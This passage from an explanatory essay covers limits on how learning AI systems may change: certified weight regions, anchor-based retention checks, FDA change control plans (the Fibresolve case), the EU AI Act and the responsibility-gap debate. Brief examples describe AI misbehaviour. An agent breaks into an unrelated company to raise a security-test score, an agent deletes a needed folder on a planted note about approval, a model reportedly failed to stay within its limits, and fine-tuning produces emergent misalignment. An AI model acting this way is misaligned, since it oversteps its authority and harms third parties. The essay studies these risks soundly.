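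The guarantee covers only the old lake, so the network can still fall into any of the new lake's holes while it learns. The network also receives an input identifying the lake, which makes it easier to keep the two apart. It had no such input in a second game, where the program collects apples and avoids poisoned ones. SafeAdapt still kept the network from choosing a poisoned apple in the old version of this game, but the network's score there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with no limit. The certificate covered only avoiding poisoned apples, so the network could lose its ability to collect many of the others, and it did.

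SafeAdapt needs a complete list of dangerous actions, and anyone who has such a list could instead block those actions while the system runs, which engineers call shielding. Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield leaves the network itself unsafe and may hide that it has forgotten safe behaviour. That matters if the shield might fail. But in the tower, a written rule that stops a lift from moving with its doors open would be simpler than a certified region and would leave the weights free to change.

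A certified region has a clearer advantage when the developer won't be there to run a shield. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a model with a certified region, so that customers could fine-tune it without accidentally removing its safeguards. A customer who wanted to remove them could still train without the projection.

### What a finite set of examples can prove

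SafeAdapt could check every dangerous position because its grids were small. For most tasks, a developer has only a sample of the situations that matter, and the certificate needs a margin for bad luck in the sample. For a property such as accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives

margin = √(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

where *N* is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples and a 5% chance, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify 90% accuracy, every setting in the box must therefore get at least 93.9% of the sample right. With 100 examples the margin is 12 points, so even a perfect result could not certify 90%.

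The formula assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the conditions the developer cares about, and that nobody used them to choose the box. If the bank's applicants change, the certificate applies only to the old ones. A program could also misjudge every applicant in a group that makes up 1% of the total and still be 90% accurate on average, so the bank would need a separate requirement for that group and enough examples to test it.

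Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, distinguish what a finite check measures from what people might infer from it. Their method holds out some old examples, called anchors, and takes new weights from any training procedure. It then tests moving the model 5%, 10%, 15% and so on of the way to those weights, each time comparing the old and new models' probabilities on every anchor. It accepts the largest move for which no anchor's probabilities change by more than a set limit, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

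They tested this on phone-sensor data from people who were walking, sitting or doing one of four other activities. The model learned from five groups of people in turn.

| Method | Final accuracy | Accuracy forgotten, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.0% | 1.01 |
| Replay of old examples | 93.2% | 0.85 |
| Held-out anchors | 88.5% | 0.00 |
| No updates after the first group | 84.4% | 0.00 |

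The anchors prevented about one point of forgetting but lowered accuracy by more than four points, which is a poor trade-off unless the old behaviour is especially important. The experiment used one layer of weights and only three random seeds.

The measured result applies only to the stored anchors. To extend it to a new situation, Ariq and Shahid need to know two more things: how far the situation can be from the nearest anchor, and how quickly the difference between the models can grow with distance. If the budget is 0.05, every situation is within 0.1 of an anchor, and the difference grows by at most 2 per unit of distance, then the difference is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25 everywhere. They could not establish either fact for the phone data, so they claim no guarantee beyond the anchors.

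Randomly chosen anchors are especially likely to miss rare dangers. The experiment could store at most 1,280 anchors. If a dangerous situation makes up one in a thousand cases, a random sample of that size has about a 28% chance of missing it entirely. A developer who knows about the danger can add an anchor for it deliberately, but this doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

Small permitted changes can also add up. Suppose a model approves a certain kind of applicant with a probability of 90%, and successive updates lower this to 80%, 68%, 55% and 42%. The KL divergence between each version and the next is less than 0.04, so all four updates pass a budget of 0.05, yet the model now usually refuses applicants it used to approve. Ariq and Shahid recommend comparing each new model with a fixed earlier version as well. A certified region with fixed boundaries doesn't have this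 problem, because its boundaries don't move with the weights.

### Large networks

Certified regions tend to become less useful as networks get deeper. Suppose a signal passes through 80 layers, each of which multiplies it by one weight. If every weight can change by 1%, the final signal can be anywhere between 45% and 222% of its original size. To keep it within 10% of that size, each weight could change by only about 0.12%. Real networks are more complicated than this chain, but interval bound propagation assumes the worst case at every layer and adds its own overestimates.

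Changes to the early layers affect every layer after them, so a certified region usually allows these layers to change very little. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in sufficiently deep networks the early layers may be effectively frozen, so that only the last ones can learn. Some methods give tighter bounds but take more computation.

Even a small update can be harmful, since a rank-1 addition to a language model's weights can cause emergent misalignment. A certificate that ruled this out would be very valuable, but none of these experiments certified changes throughout a large language model.

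### Properties that nobody has written down

The bank's requirement was easy to certify because it was a statement about a score. Many other requirements, such as refusing harmful requests, are harder to express this way. A chatbot's developer can certify, at least in principle, that it will keep refusing the requests on a list, but the certificate would not cover harmful requests that nobody had listed.

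Limits are harder to guarantee when outputs are longer. A classifier gives one answer to each input, whereas a language model's next word depends on everything written so far. Ariq and Shahid point out that a guarantee for such a model must cover the conversations that could develop as well as the opening prompts.

The written property may also be wrong. Suppose the bank certifies that its program will keep agreeing with 95% of its past decisions, and an auditor then finds that many of those decisions were discriminatory. The projection would resist the correction as firmly as it resists a harmful update. Ariq and Shahid therefore want explicit exceptions, authorised by a person, for updates that correct harmful behaviour, although anyone who can grant those exceptions can also remove the protection.

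## Rules that fix permitted changes in advance

Nobody has yet certified a useful range of weights for a large network, but regulators have a less exact way to limit learning. They can ask a manufacturer to state in advance which changes it will make and which tests each must pass, then let it make those changes without applying again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices.

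### Approving a product that will change

When the FDA authorises a device, it relies on tests of one version. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes how an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, traditional approval assumes that a product stays the same throughout its life.

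A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer whose software could improve every few months may therefore leave an inferior version in hospitals to avoid the paperwork. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers get planned changes authorized in advance, and Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how it works for AI, and the agency issued the current edition in August 2025.

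Under this system, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make any change that follows the plan without a new application. An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance on these plans isn't legally binding. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can respond with seizures or court orders.

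### What goes into a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

The plan first describes the changes. For the monitor, this would be retraining on more data to reduce false alarms while still catching about as many unstable patients. The FDA wants a few specific changes that can each be tested. The manufacturer also states how often it will make them, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

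The next part of the plan is a protocol for making and testing the changes. It covers where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, what score the new version must reach and how users will learn about it. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

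The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing it only with the latest version would let small losses add up, which is why Ariq and Shahid also recommended a fixed comparison.

The last part is an impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, the manufacturer might plan to reduce false alarms and to accept signals from a cheaper sensor. Each change could be safe alone. But if the cheaper sensor is noisier, a model that reduces false alarms by ignoring noisy readings might miss signs that a patient is in danger.

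The FDA calls updates that software installs automatically "continuous learning". It says it will consider plans that include them and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of these updates. This is close to the bounded adaptation that engineers have tried to achieve with mathematics, although the FDA does not ask for a proof.

### Fibresolve, from approval to second version

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The program analyses a CT scan with a neural network and reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". It doesn't mark anything on the scan, and doctors cannot infer from its answer which signs of disease are present. They are in much the same position as the bank's rejected applicant, except that they can weigh the answer against other evidence.

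The FDA therefore had to judge Fibresolve mainly by its results. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The program flagged 41% of the patients with IPF and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. A panel of experts who saw the scans and medical charts, but no biopsies, identified 13% of the IPF cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. The experts followed diagnostic guidelines stricter than today's, which probably made the program look better by comparison.

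The FDA disagreed with how the study defined success, but concluded that the program offered a "small probable benefit" as one part of a wider diagnosis. It also warned that the results might not hold for modern equipment because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, and it required the manufacturer, Imvaria, to run another study with modern scans.

Imvaria later applied to add a change control plan. The FDA's database shows that it received the application on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November, just over four months later. According to the summary published with the clearance by the FDA (2025), Imvaria may make three kinds of change:

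- redesign the network
- train it on new data
- add inputs such as age, sex and measurements of lung function, while keeping the CT scan

For each kind of change, the summary lists the main risk as worse performance, or performance that carries over less well to other patients. Imvaria must show that a new version is at least equivalent to the previous one, using the same statistical standards as for the original device.

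These permissions are broad enough that Imvaria could replace the whole network, which would be impossible within a certified region of the old network's weights. The plan limits the program's purpose and how badly it may score, but hardly limits its internal workings.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). They kept the original network and added another that uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath. Patients without these measurements still get the original version. The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients as before.

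| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF correctly flagged, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients wrongly flagged, out of 217 | 29 (13.4%) | 26 (12.0%) |

The versions disagreed about only 10 patients, and the totals imply that the new version was right about 8 of them. A fair coin tossed ten times would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the improvement could be luck. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the improvement was not statistically significant.

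The plan required evidence that neither sensitivity (the share of IPF patients flagged) nor specificity (the share of other patients not flagged) had fallen by more than 10 percentage points, but it did not require an improvement. The second version passed easily, because the data made a loss of more than about 1 point unlikely for either measure. Ten points is still a generous allowance for a program that finds 41% of cases, because a drop that large would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it used to find. New versions also had to meet the original device's minimum standards, so a version with such a large drop would be less likely to qualify.

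Using the same patients again made the comparison fairer, because differences between patient groups could not explain the result. But a test becomes less trustworthy each time a developer reuses it. If a company tests 20 versions that are all slightly too poor to release, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. Nothing in the paper suggests that Imvaria did this, but a plan that permits repeated updates will eventually need new test patients. The FDA's warning about old scans also applies to the second version, because it was tested on the same scans.

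The researchers did not separate the effects of age, sex and lung capacity, so nobody knows which of them changed the ten answers. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of the IPF cases. The new inputs therefore did not improve detection of the early cases that are hardest to see on a scan.

The paper states that the plan was part of the device's original authorisation, but the FDA's records show that the agency cleared it separately, after authorising the device.

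### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that the FDA authorised 168 AI-enabled devices in 2024. One in six (28) had change control plans, and 15 of those were in radiology.

That share cannot be applied to every AI-enabled device in use. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found 1,614 authorisations between 1995 and June 2026, and 637 of them came before 2023. The law on change control plans was only days old when that year began. It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that retrains itself continuously while in use. Fibresolve's developers made its second version themselves and tested it as a finished product.

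### European rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. These include programs that judge whether people are creditworthy, so the Act would cover the bank's mortgage program. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification".

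Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The bank's supplier could therefore declare that the program will adjust its weights every month on new repayment records, within stated limits on performance. If the program later started using applicants' social media posts, which the supplier had not declared, the exception would not cover that change.

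In the American system, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changes before authorising it. Under the AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for credit scoring and most of the other uses listed as high-risk. A provider that wants more freedom to change its system later has a reason to describe its planned changes vaguely, and no outside body has to approve the description first.

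Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain. Suppose 10% of borrowers in one district default, but by bad luck, 10 of a bank's first 50 borrowers there default. The bank's lending program estimates the risk at 20% and stops lending in the district. It then receives no more repayment records, so its estimate stays at 20% however long it keeps learning. If the bank deliberately lent to another 100 people in the district and 10 of them defaulted, the estimate would fall to 20 out of 150, or about 13%.

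Neither provision has been tested in practice. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type.

Aviation regulation is more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that covers only models whose weights are frozen before approval, which excludes models that keep learning in operation. A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the result. This makes the system somewhat less adaptable, but it also means that the model does not change during a flight. NASA's experience with the F-15 suggests why that matters, since its pilots set off rolling oscillations while they and the network were both adapting.

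### Language models released by version

Developers of the most capable language models also train a version, test it and then decide whether to release it. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits on what it was allowed to do.

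Testing each version worked here because OpenAI had a finished model to test and could cancel its release. If a model already in use had developed the same fault by learning from its users, it would have acted outside its limits in real work before anyone tested for the fault. OpenAI would also have had to find out when the fault began and which copies had it.

But the decision was OpenAI's own. Under an FDA plan, a manufacturer sets the pass mark before it trains the new version, and has to abandon the change if it falls short. A company that chooses its standard after seeing the results may be tempted to choose one its model meets, especially if a competitor is about to release something.

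Testing by version also misses changes that don't alter the weights, such as changes to a model's stored notes or the tools it can use, which also affect what it does. Suppose a developer tests an agent that can read a company's files but not delete them. A customer later connects a tool that can delete files, and the agent's notes come to include "the manager always approves clean-ups". The agent then deletes a folder that somebody needed. This version of the agent had passed its tests, but nobody had tested it with that tool and that note.

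The FDA defines a change more broadly, to include changes to any part of the device and how people use it, not only to the weights. In another of its hypothetical examples, a program assesses skin lesions in photographs, and its plan allows the manufacturer to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. To use heat-sensing cameras instead, the manufacturer would need a new application, because the plan doesn't mention them. A version of the program for patients instead of doctors would also need one, even if it analysed the photographs in the same way.

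Developers of language models could adopt the same definition. They could list the tools an agent may use, test the agent with notes built up over months, and repeat the tests when either changes. But they could not test every combination, because 20 optional tools allow over a million, even before counting the notes, which differ for every user. The FDA faces a smaller version of this problem when a device adapts to each hospital, and asks the manufacturer to state which local conditions justify a difference. A developer might similarly allow notes about a user's preferences but not notes about what the agent has permission to do.

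### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan like the FDA's can permit only changes that somebody has already thought of, yet people want learning systems partly because they can handle situations nobody anticipated. In one version of the FDA's intensive-care monitor example, retraining leaves the false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. This might save lives, but the manufacturer has to submit a new application before it can offer the feature.

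Defenders of the plan can reply that this is its purpose. The manufacturer's tests were designed to show whether the alarm sounds when a patient is unstable, not how often a prediction is wrong or whether early treatment does more good than harm. Suppose the monitor watches 1,000 stable patients, of whom 20 will become unstable. It gives early warnings for 18 of those 20 and for 49 (5%) of the other 980. This means 73% of its 67 warnings are false, and doctors who act on them may give powerful drugs to people who don't need them. The feature might still be worthwhile, but that needs to be tested.

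The reply is convincing when the old version still works, because a new application only delays the improvement, but less so when the old version has begun to fail. If hospitals switch to a type of scanner that the plan doesn't cover, a program like Fibresolve may get worse while its manufacturer waits for permission to fix it. Returning to an earlier version would not help, since the earlier versions were also trained on images from the old scanners. The manufacturer can prepare without knowing what will go wrong, by monitoring results and deciding in advance how bad they must get before doctors stop using the program. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will respond to unexpected poor performance and whether they have criteria for going back to a previous version.

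A plan may also permit too much, because a developer can foresee training on new data without foreseeing its effects on the network. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice made some language models give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, and a plan that listed "fine-tuning on financial conversations" would have permitted it. Whether anyone noticed the harmful answers would depend on the tests. Fibresolve gives one of two answers about one disease, so testing a new version on a few hundred well-chosen patients can reveal most of what matters about it. But a chatbot's developer would have to test it on subjects far from the new training data, and write those tests into the plan before knowing which subjects the training would affect.

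## Who is responsible when a learning machine does harm

If a learning machine passes every planned test and then harms somebody in a way that nobody foresaw, it is unclear whom the victim can fairly blame. Matthias argued in 2004 that in some cases the victim can fairly blame nobody, and he called this the responsibility gap.

### Matthias's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose a different action.
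2. An operating manual gives the operator this control by stating what the machine will do in normal use.
3. A machine that changes its own rules during use has no such manual, because nobody can say in advance what it will do.
4. So it is unfair to blame either the operator or the manufacturer for what the machine does as a result.

With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual doesn't have to be written down. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is solely responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

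Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, and society would bear the loss. Matthias expects learning machines to make such cases more common. He thinks people will keep using these machines because fixed programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

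One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the wait. Even a proof that the lift will eventually reach the lowest possible average wait would not rule out such delays, because a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors along the way.

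The same problem may arise with frozen models. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents that might commit crimes. Developers cannot predict what these agents will do, and neither can users, since an agent may make mistakes or follow instructions an outsider has slipped into its input. Freezing the weights therefore closes the responsibility gap only if it also lets someone predict what the system will do.

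### What the lift's makers could have foreseen

The makers could have predicted that somebody might wait a very long time, because the lift's goal was to minimise overall waiting time, though nobody could have predicted that it would be this executive on this floor on this day. Suppose 1,000 passengers each wait 30 seconds. If neglecting one distant call leaves one person waiting for half an hour but lets the lifts reach the other 999 in 28 seconds, the average falls to 29.8 seconds, which is an improvement by the makers' own measure.

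The makers could have measured the square of each wait instead. Neglecting the distant call would then make the total more than four times as high, so training would discourage it. They could also have added a written rule that sends the next free lift to any call older than five minutes.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, makes this point more generally. People choose every learning system's objective before it learns anything, as well as its training data, where to use it and what to ask it to do. Hilbert argues that no existing system can replace its objective with one unconnected to these choices, so responsibility never disappears. Each person's share depends on how specific their intentions were and on what they knew or should have known. In one of his examples, an operator turned off an AI agent's safety controls and told it only to score well on a security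 test. The agent broke into an unrelated company to raise its score. Hilbert thinks such behaviour increases the responsibility of whoever set the goal.

Hilbert compares a learning system to a die, whose maker chooses the number of sides but not which one comes up. In his example, rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. He gives the chance as 0.01%, which is roughly right for one particular number, but the chance for any number is about 0.08%. He thinks a clear warning might shift responsibility to the user. But if 1,000 customers each roll the die five times, there is a 54% chance that at least one will suffer the damage, so the maker cannot call it a surprise just because nobody knew which customer it would be.

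Hilbert's chain of choices always leads to somebody, but that person may have done nothing wrong. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child and injures him. The makers could have foreseen that a moving robot might hit a child, and limited its speed. If the galloping had shaken a heavy picture off the wall of the flat next door, it would be much harder to say what they should have done differently. Matthias's argument is strongest for harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so it is weaker for the executive's long wait, which was foreseeable.

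California's law makes a similar distinction. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend a civil case by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The lift's manufacturer could not escape a claim there by saying that the lift had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the wait, which is the argument that matters most to Matthias.

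### Paying, explaining and taking the blame

Some critics deny that responsibility requires control. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, describes work by Santoro and colleagues, who point out that people are often held responsible for things they could not control. Strict liability, for example, can make a company pay for harm without proof that it was at fault. Johnson also cites Nagenborg and colleagues, who argue that engineers have a professional duty to answer for the machines they create, even if they can't control them.

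Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion seem broader than it is. The executive's firm may want money, an explanation or somebody to blame. A law that made the manufacturer pay would give it a reason to prevent long waits, and it could buy insurance and add the cost to its prices. But a legal duty to pay would not show that the manufacturer deserved blame.

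In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that people can owe an explanation even when they are not at fault. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, for instance by explaining what precautions they took. When an AI system does harm, many people may be answerable in this way, including programmers, testers and users, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap.

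On this view, the lift's manufacturer owes the executive an account of how the lift learns and what the company did to prevent long waits. The company can give that account even if nobody can work out why the lift ignored the 34th floor. It is less clear that a tester whose work hardly affected the lift "caused" the wait, and Kiener's view is harder to apply when many people each contributed a little.

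Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish the problem of "many hands" from a true responsibility gap. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design had several faults. Many people were responsible, and it was hard to establish how much each had contributed. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that every supposed responsibility gap in AI is a case of either many hands or group responsibility. If that is right, courts mainly need better ways to divide responsibility. Hilbert suggests borrowing from American law on cleaning up pollution, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise.

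### Is it wrong to deploy an unpredictable machine?

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) review the debate in *Responsibility Before Freedom* and describe four camps. Pessimists agree with Matthias that the responsibility gap is real and has no solution. Solutionists think somebody can close it, trivialisers deny that it is a serious concern, and differentialists distinguish several kinds of gap.

One proposal is that people who deploy a machine they know could go wrong take a moral gamble, and are responsible if they lose. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a tourist also knows that someone might rob her or that her plane might crash, but she isn't responsible if either happens.

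The comparison is weak because the tourist mainly risks harm to herself, and if somebody robs her, the robber is to blame. An owner who installs learning lifts gets the savings, while other people bear much of the risk. The owner is more like somebody who keeps a wild animal, and the law often makes such people pay for any injury the animal causes. But if the learning lifts cause less harm than the fixed ones they replace, it is hard to see what the owner did wrong by choosing them. The proposal therefore works best when a machine adds to other people's risks without a good reason.

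The review also discusses Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who would treat harm from a sufficiently safe machine as an accident. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes unusually few mistakes is still responsible when he does something wrong. But the employee is a person who can do wrong, whereas it is still disputed whether anybody did wrong when a machine causes harm.

Their own solution is to hold the user responsible. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, because it cannot recognise other people's rights or properly be blamed. A user who chooses to use the machine lends it her own right to act, and so accepts responsibility before anything goes wrong. They expect this to push companies to make safer machines. But buyers can push for safety only if they can tell a safe machine from a dangerous one, and the tower's owner knows far less about the lifts than the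 company that chose the lifts' objective.

Johnson thinks a responsibility gap would result from human choices, not from a machine's complexity. People might decide to use machines that nobody understands, but to hold nobody responsible for them would be a separate decision. In her view, a good reason to hold people responsible is that it keeps pressure on developers to make their products safe and reliable.

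Matthias could reply that assigning somebody a duty does not make it fair to blame them. Blame is much fairer if they accepted the duty beforehand. If the lift company agrees in its contract to answer for any wait over ten minutes, and charges for the risk, the executive's firm can fairly bill it for a longer wait. Such a contract requires somebody who can sign it and will still be there when a claim is made. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps running after its owner has gone.

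### Would a gap matter?

Among the trivialisers, Köhler compares AI systems to trained dogs and treats the hard cases as accidents. Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are morally important even if they exist. His doubt seems reasonable in the executive's case, provided that insurance covers the loss and the company fixes the lift. It is less convincing after a death, when the family may feel strongly that somebody deserves punishment. Dismissing the gap is also dangerous if nobody has to pay, because nobody has a financial reason to prevent the next accident.

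Another criticism is that the idea of a responsibility gap is confused. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about how important reactions such as resentment are to responsibility. The lift's makers, for example, may not be responsible if that means deserving resentment, but they probably are if it means owing the executive an explanation.

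### Can a plan of permitted changes serve as a manual?

Matthias assumed that a machine that keeps changing cannot have a manual. A change control plan is close to a manual, because it states which changes the manufacturer may make and how well each new version must perform, but it doesn't state what the system will do in each case.

Matthias would probably have found this inadequate. He considered the statement that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, and replied that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But instructions for ordinary products also describe risks statistically. A leaflet may say that a medicine gives 1 patient in 100 a rash, and a doctor can use that to decide whether to prescribe it without knowing which patient will get the rash. Matthias himself accepts something similar for a program that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist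 is available. The program is designed to miss fewer cancers even if it gives more false alarms, and he thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmer for those false alarms if everyone clearly knows the program's limits beforehand.

A manual is more useful if it states a limit that holds in every case than if it states an average. The manufacturer of the lift that learned how long to hold its doors could guarantee that the planned time would never exceed 30 seconds, whatever the lift learned. If the manufacturer of the executive's lift had guaranteed that nobody would wait over ten minutes, his half-hour wait would have been a defect, like the exploding candle. A learning machine can therefore have a manual if somebody has limited what it can learn.

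Such a plan could divide responsibility like this:

| What went wrong | Who would normally answer for it |
|---|---|
| The system made an error of a kind and frequency that the plan disclosed | The operator who chose to rely on it |
| A new version performed worse than the plan allowed | The manufacturer |
| The operator used the system for something outside the plan | The operator |
| The system caused a kind of harm that the plan never tested for | Whoever should have foreseen it, if anyone |

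The last row leaves part of Matthias's gap open.

William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, suggests a similar arrangement for military systems in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). A commander could assume that a system is lawful to use within the limits set by the documents the state issues with it. A change in the intended use would require further legal advice. Boothby also warns that people may be unable to find out what went wrong inside an AI system, and therefore unable to allocate responsibility. They would not know which row of the table applied. To deal with this, Hilbert would presume that a system was defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company can show that it took adequate care.

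Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that officials often avoid blame by relying on procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody is to blame, and they expect an AI system to serve this purpose even better. Giving officials the power to override the system may not help, because letting it decide is safer for their careers. An official who overrides it will be blamed if the decision turns out badly.

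### The argument from precedent

People can have a complaint about a decision system even if it has not injured them and somebody takes responsibility for it, because they may be unable to plan their lives around its decisions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this need for predictability with the legal principle of *stare decisis*, which binds judges to follow earlier decisions where possible. They argue that following precedent makes sense even though better methods keep appearing, because law is valuable partly for being predictable. Two companies can write a contract because they know how a court will enforce it. An algorithm that takes over a social function may therefore need to be somewhat predictable to the people it governs, even if this makes it less accurate.

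Suppose a bank retrains its lending model every month. On 31 March the model approves an applicant, and on 1 April the retrained version refuses her neighbour, whose application is identical. The new version makes 90 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, down from 100. If it corrects 40 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones, 70 of every 1,000 applicants get a different answer, while the total number of mistakes falls by 10.

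The neighbour can object that the bank treated her differently from somebody just like her. Another customer may have spent a year paying off his car loan because this used to improve an applicant's chances, but April's version ignores car loans.

Freezing the model would ensure that identical applicants got the same answer, but customers still couldn't plan unless somebody could tell them what the model required. They could plan from a short list of rules. The bank could also let customers test imaginary applications on the current version and promise to honour the answers for six months. If one applicant in five relied on an answer from the previous version, the bank would still make only about 2 of the 10 mistakes per 1,000 that the update would otherwise prevent. It would make more of them as the old answers became more out of date, but it could keep improving the model.

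The argument from precedent supports giving advance notice and keeping promises more strongly than it supports freezing a model. Laws also change, and people can usually plan around a new statute if they hear about it before it applies.

Predictability is also less desirable when people would use it to cheat. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms to resist manipulation, and give the example of a scanner that looks for bombs in luggage. Passengers should be able to predict that it will let ordinary bags through, without a bomber being able to work out which shape would hide a bomb. A bank has the same problem, because information that helps honest applicants to qualify can also help dishonest ones to look as if they do.

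Consistency also doesn't help people if the earlier decisions were unjust. If the bank rejected a black applicant because of an old address, she gains very little from knowing that it will reject her again next year.

### The duty to adapt

Hilbert describes a US healthcare program that helped decide which patients would get extra care. Similar tools affect about 200 million Americans a year. The designers used past healthcare costs to estimate how much care patients needed, and this biased the program against Black patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one had more trouble getting treatment, so their care cost $3,000 last year while the other's cost $5,000. A program that offers extra care to everyone whose care cost over $4,000 will leave out the patient who has already had less treatment.

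The designers can say they did not know about the bias only until somebody discovers it. Hilbert cites a cyberbullying case which established that parents have a continuing duty to supervise a child once they know about the child's harmful behaviour online, and he applies the same principle to companies and their AI systems.

Matthias's own view of responsibility supports this duty. He excuses people who could not predict or control what their machine would do. But an owner who knows about the bias can predict that an unchanged program will keep leaving out the same kind of patient, and can correct it or switch it off. An owner who does neither has the knowledge and control that Matthias requires for blame.

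People can meet a duty to correct a program without letting it learn by itself. If the healthcare program had kept learning from new bills, it might have become better at predicting costs while remaining just as unfair. To fix it, people had to notice that cost was a poor measure of need and choose a different objective.

It may be hard to decide how quickly to release a correction. Suppose the program wrongly leaves out 20 patients a month and testing a corrected version takes three months. Waiting for the results would mean leaving out 60 patients. If the untested correction had a 10% chance of leaving out 300 patients before anybody noticed, and otherwise worked perfectly, it would leave out 30 on average. With a 30% chance it would leave out 90, and without tests nobody can say which chance is closer to the truth. The hospital might do better to suspend the program and let doctors choose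 the patients during testing. If the doctors wrongly left out 8 a month, the total would be 24.

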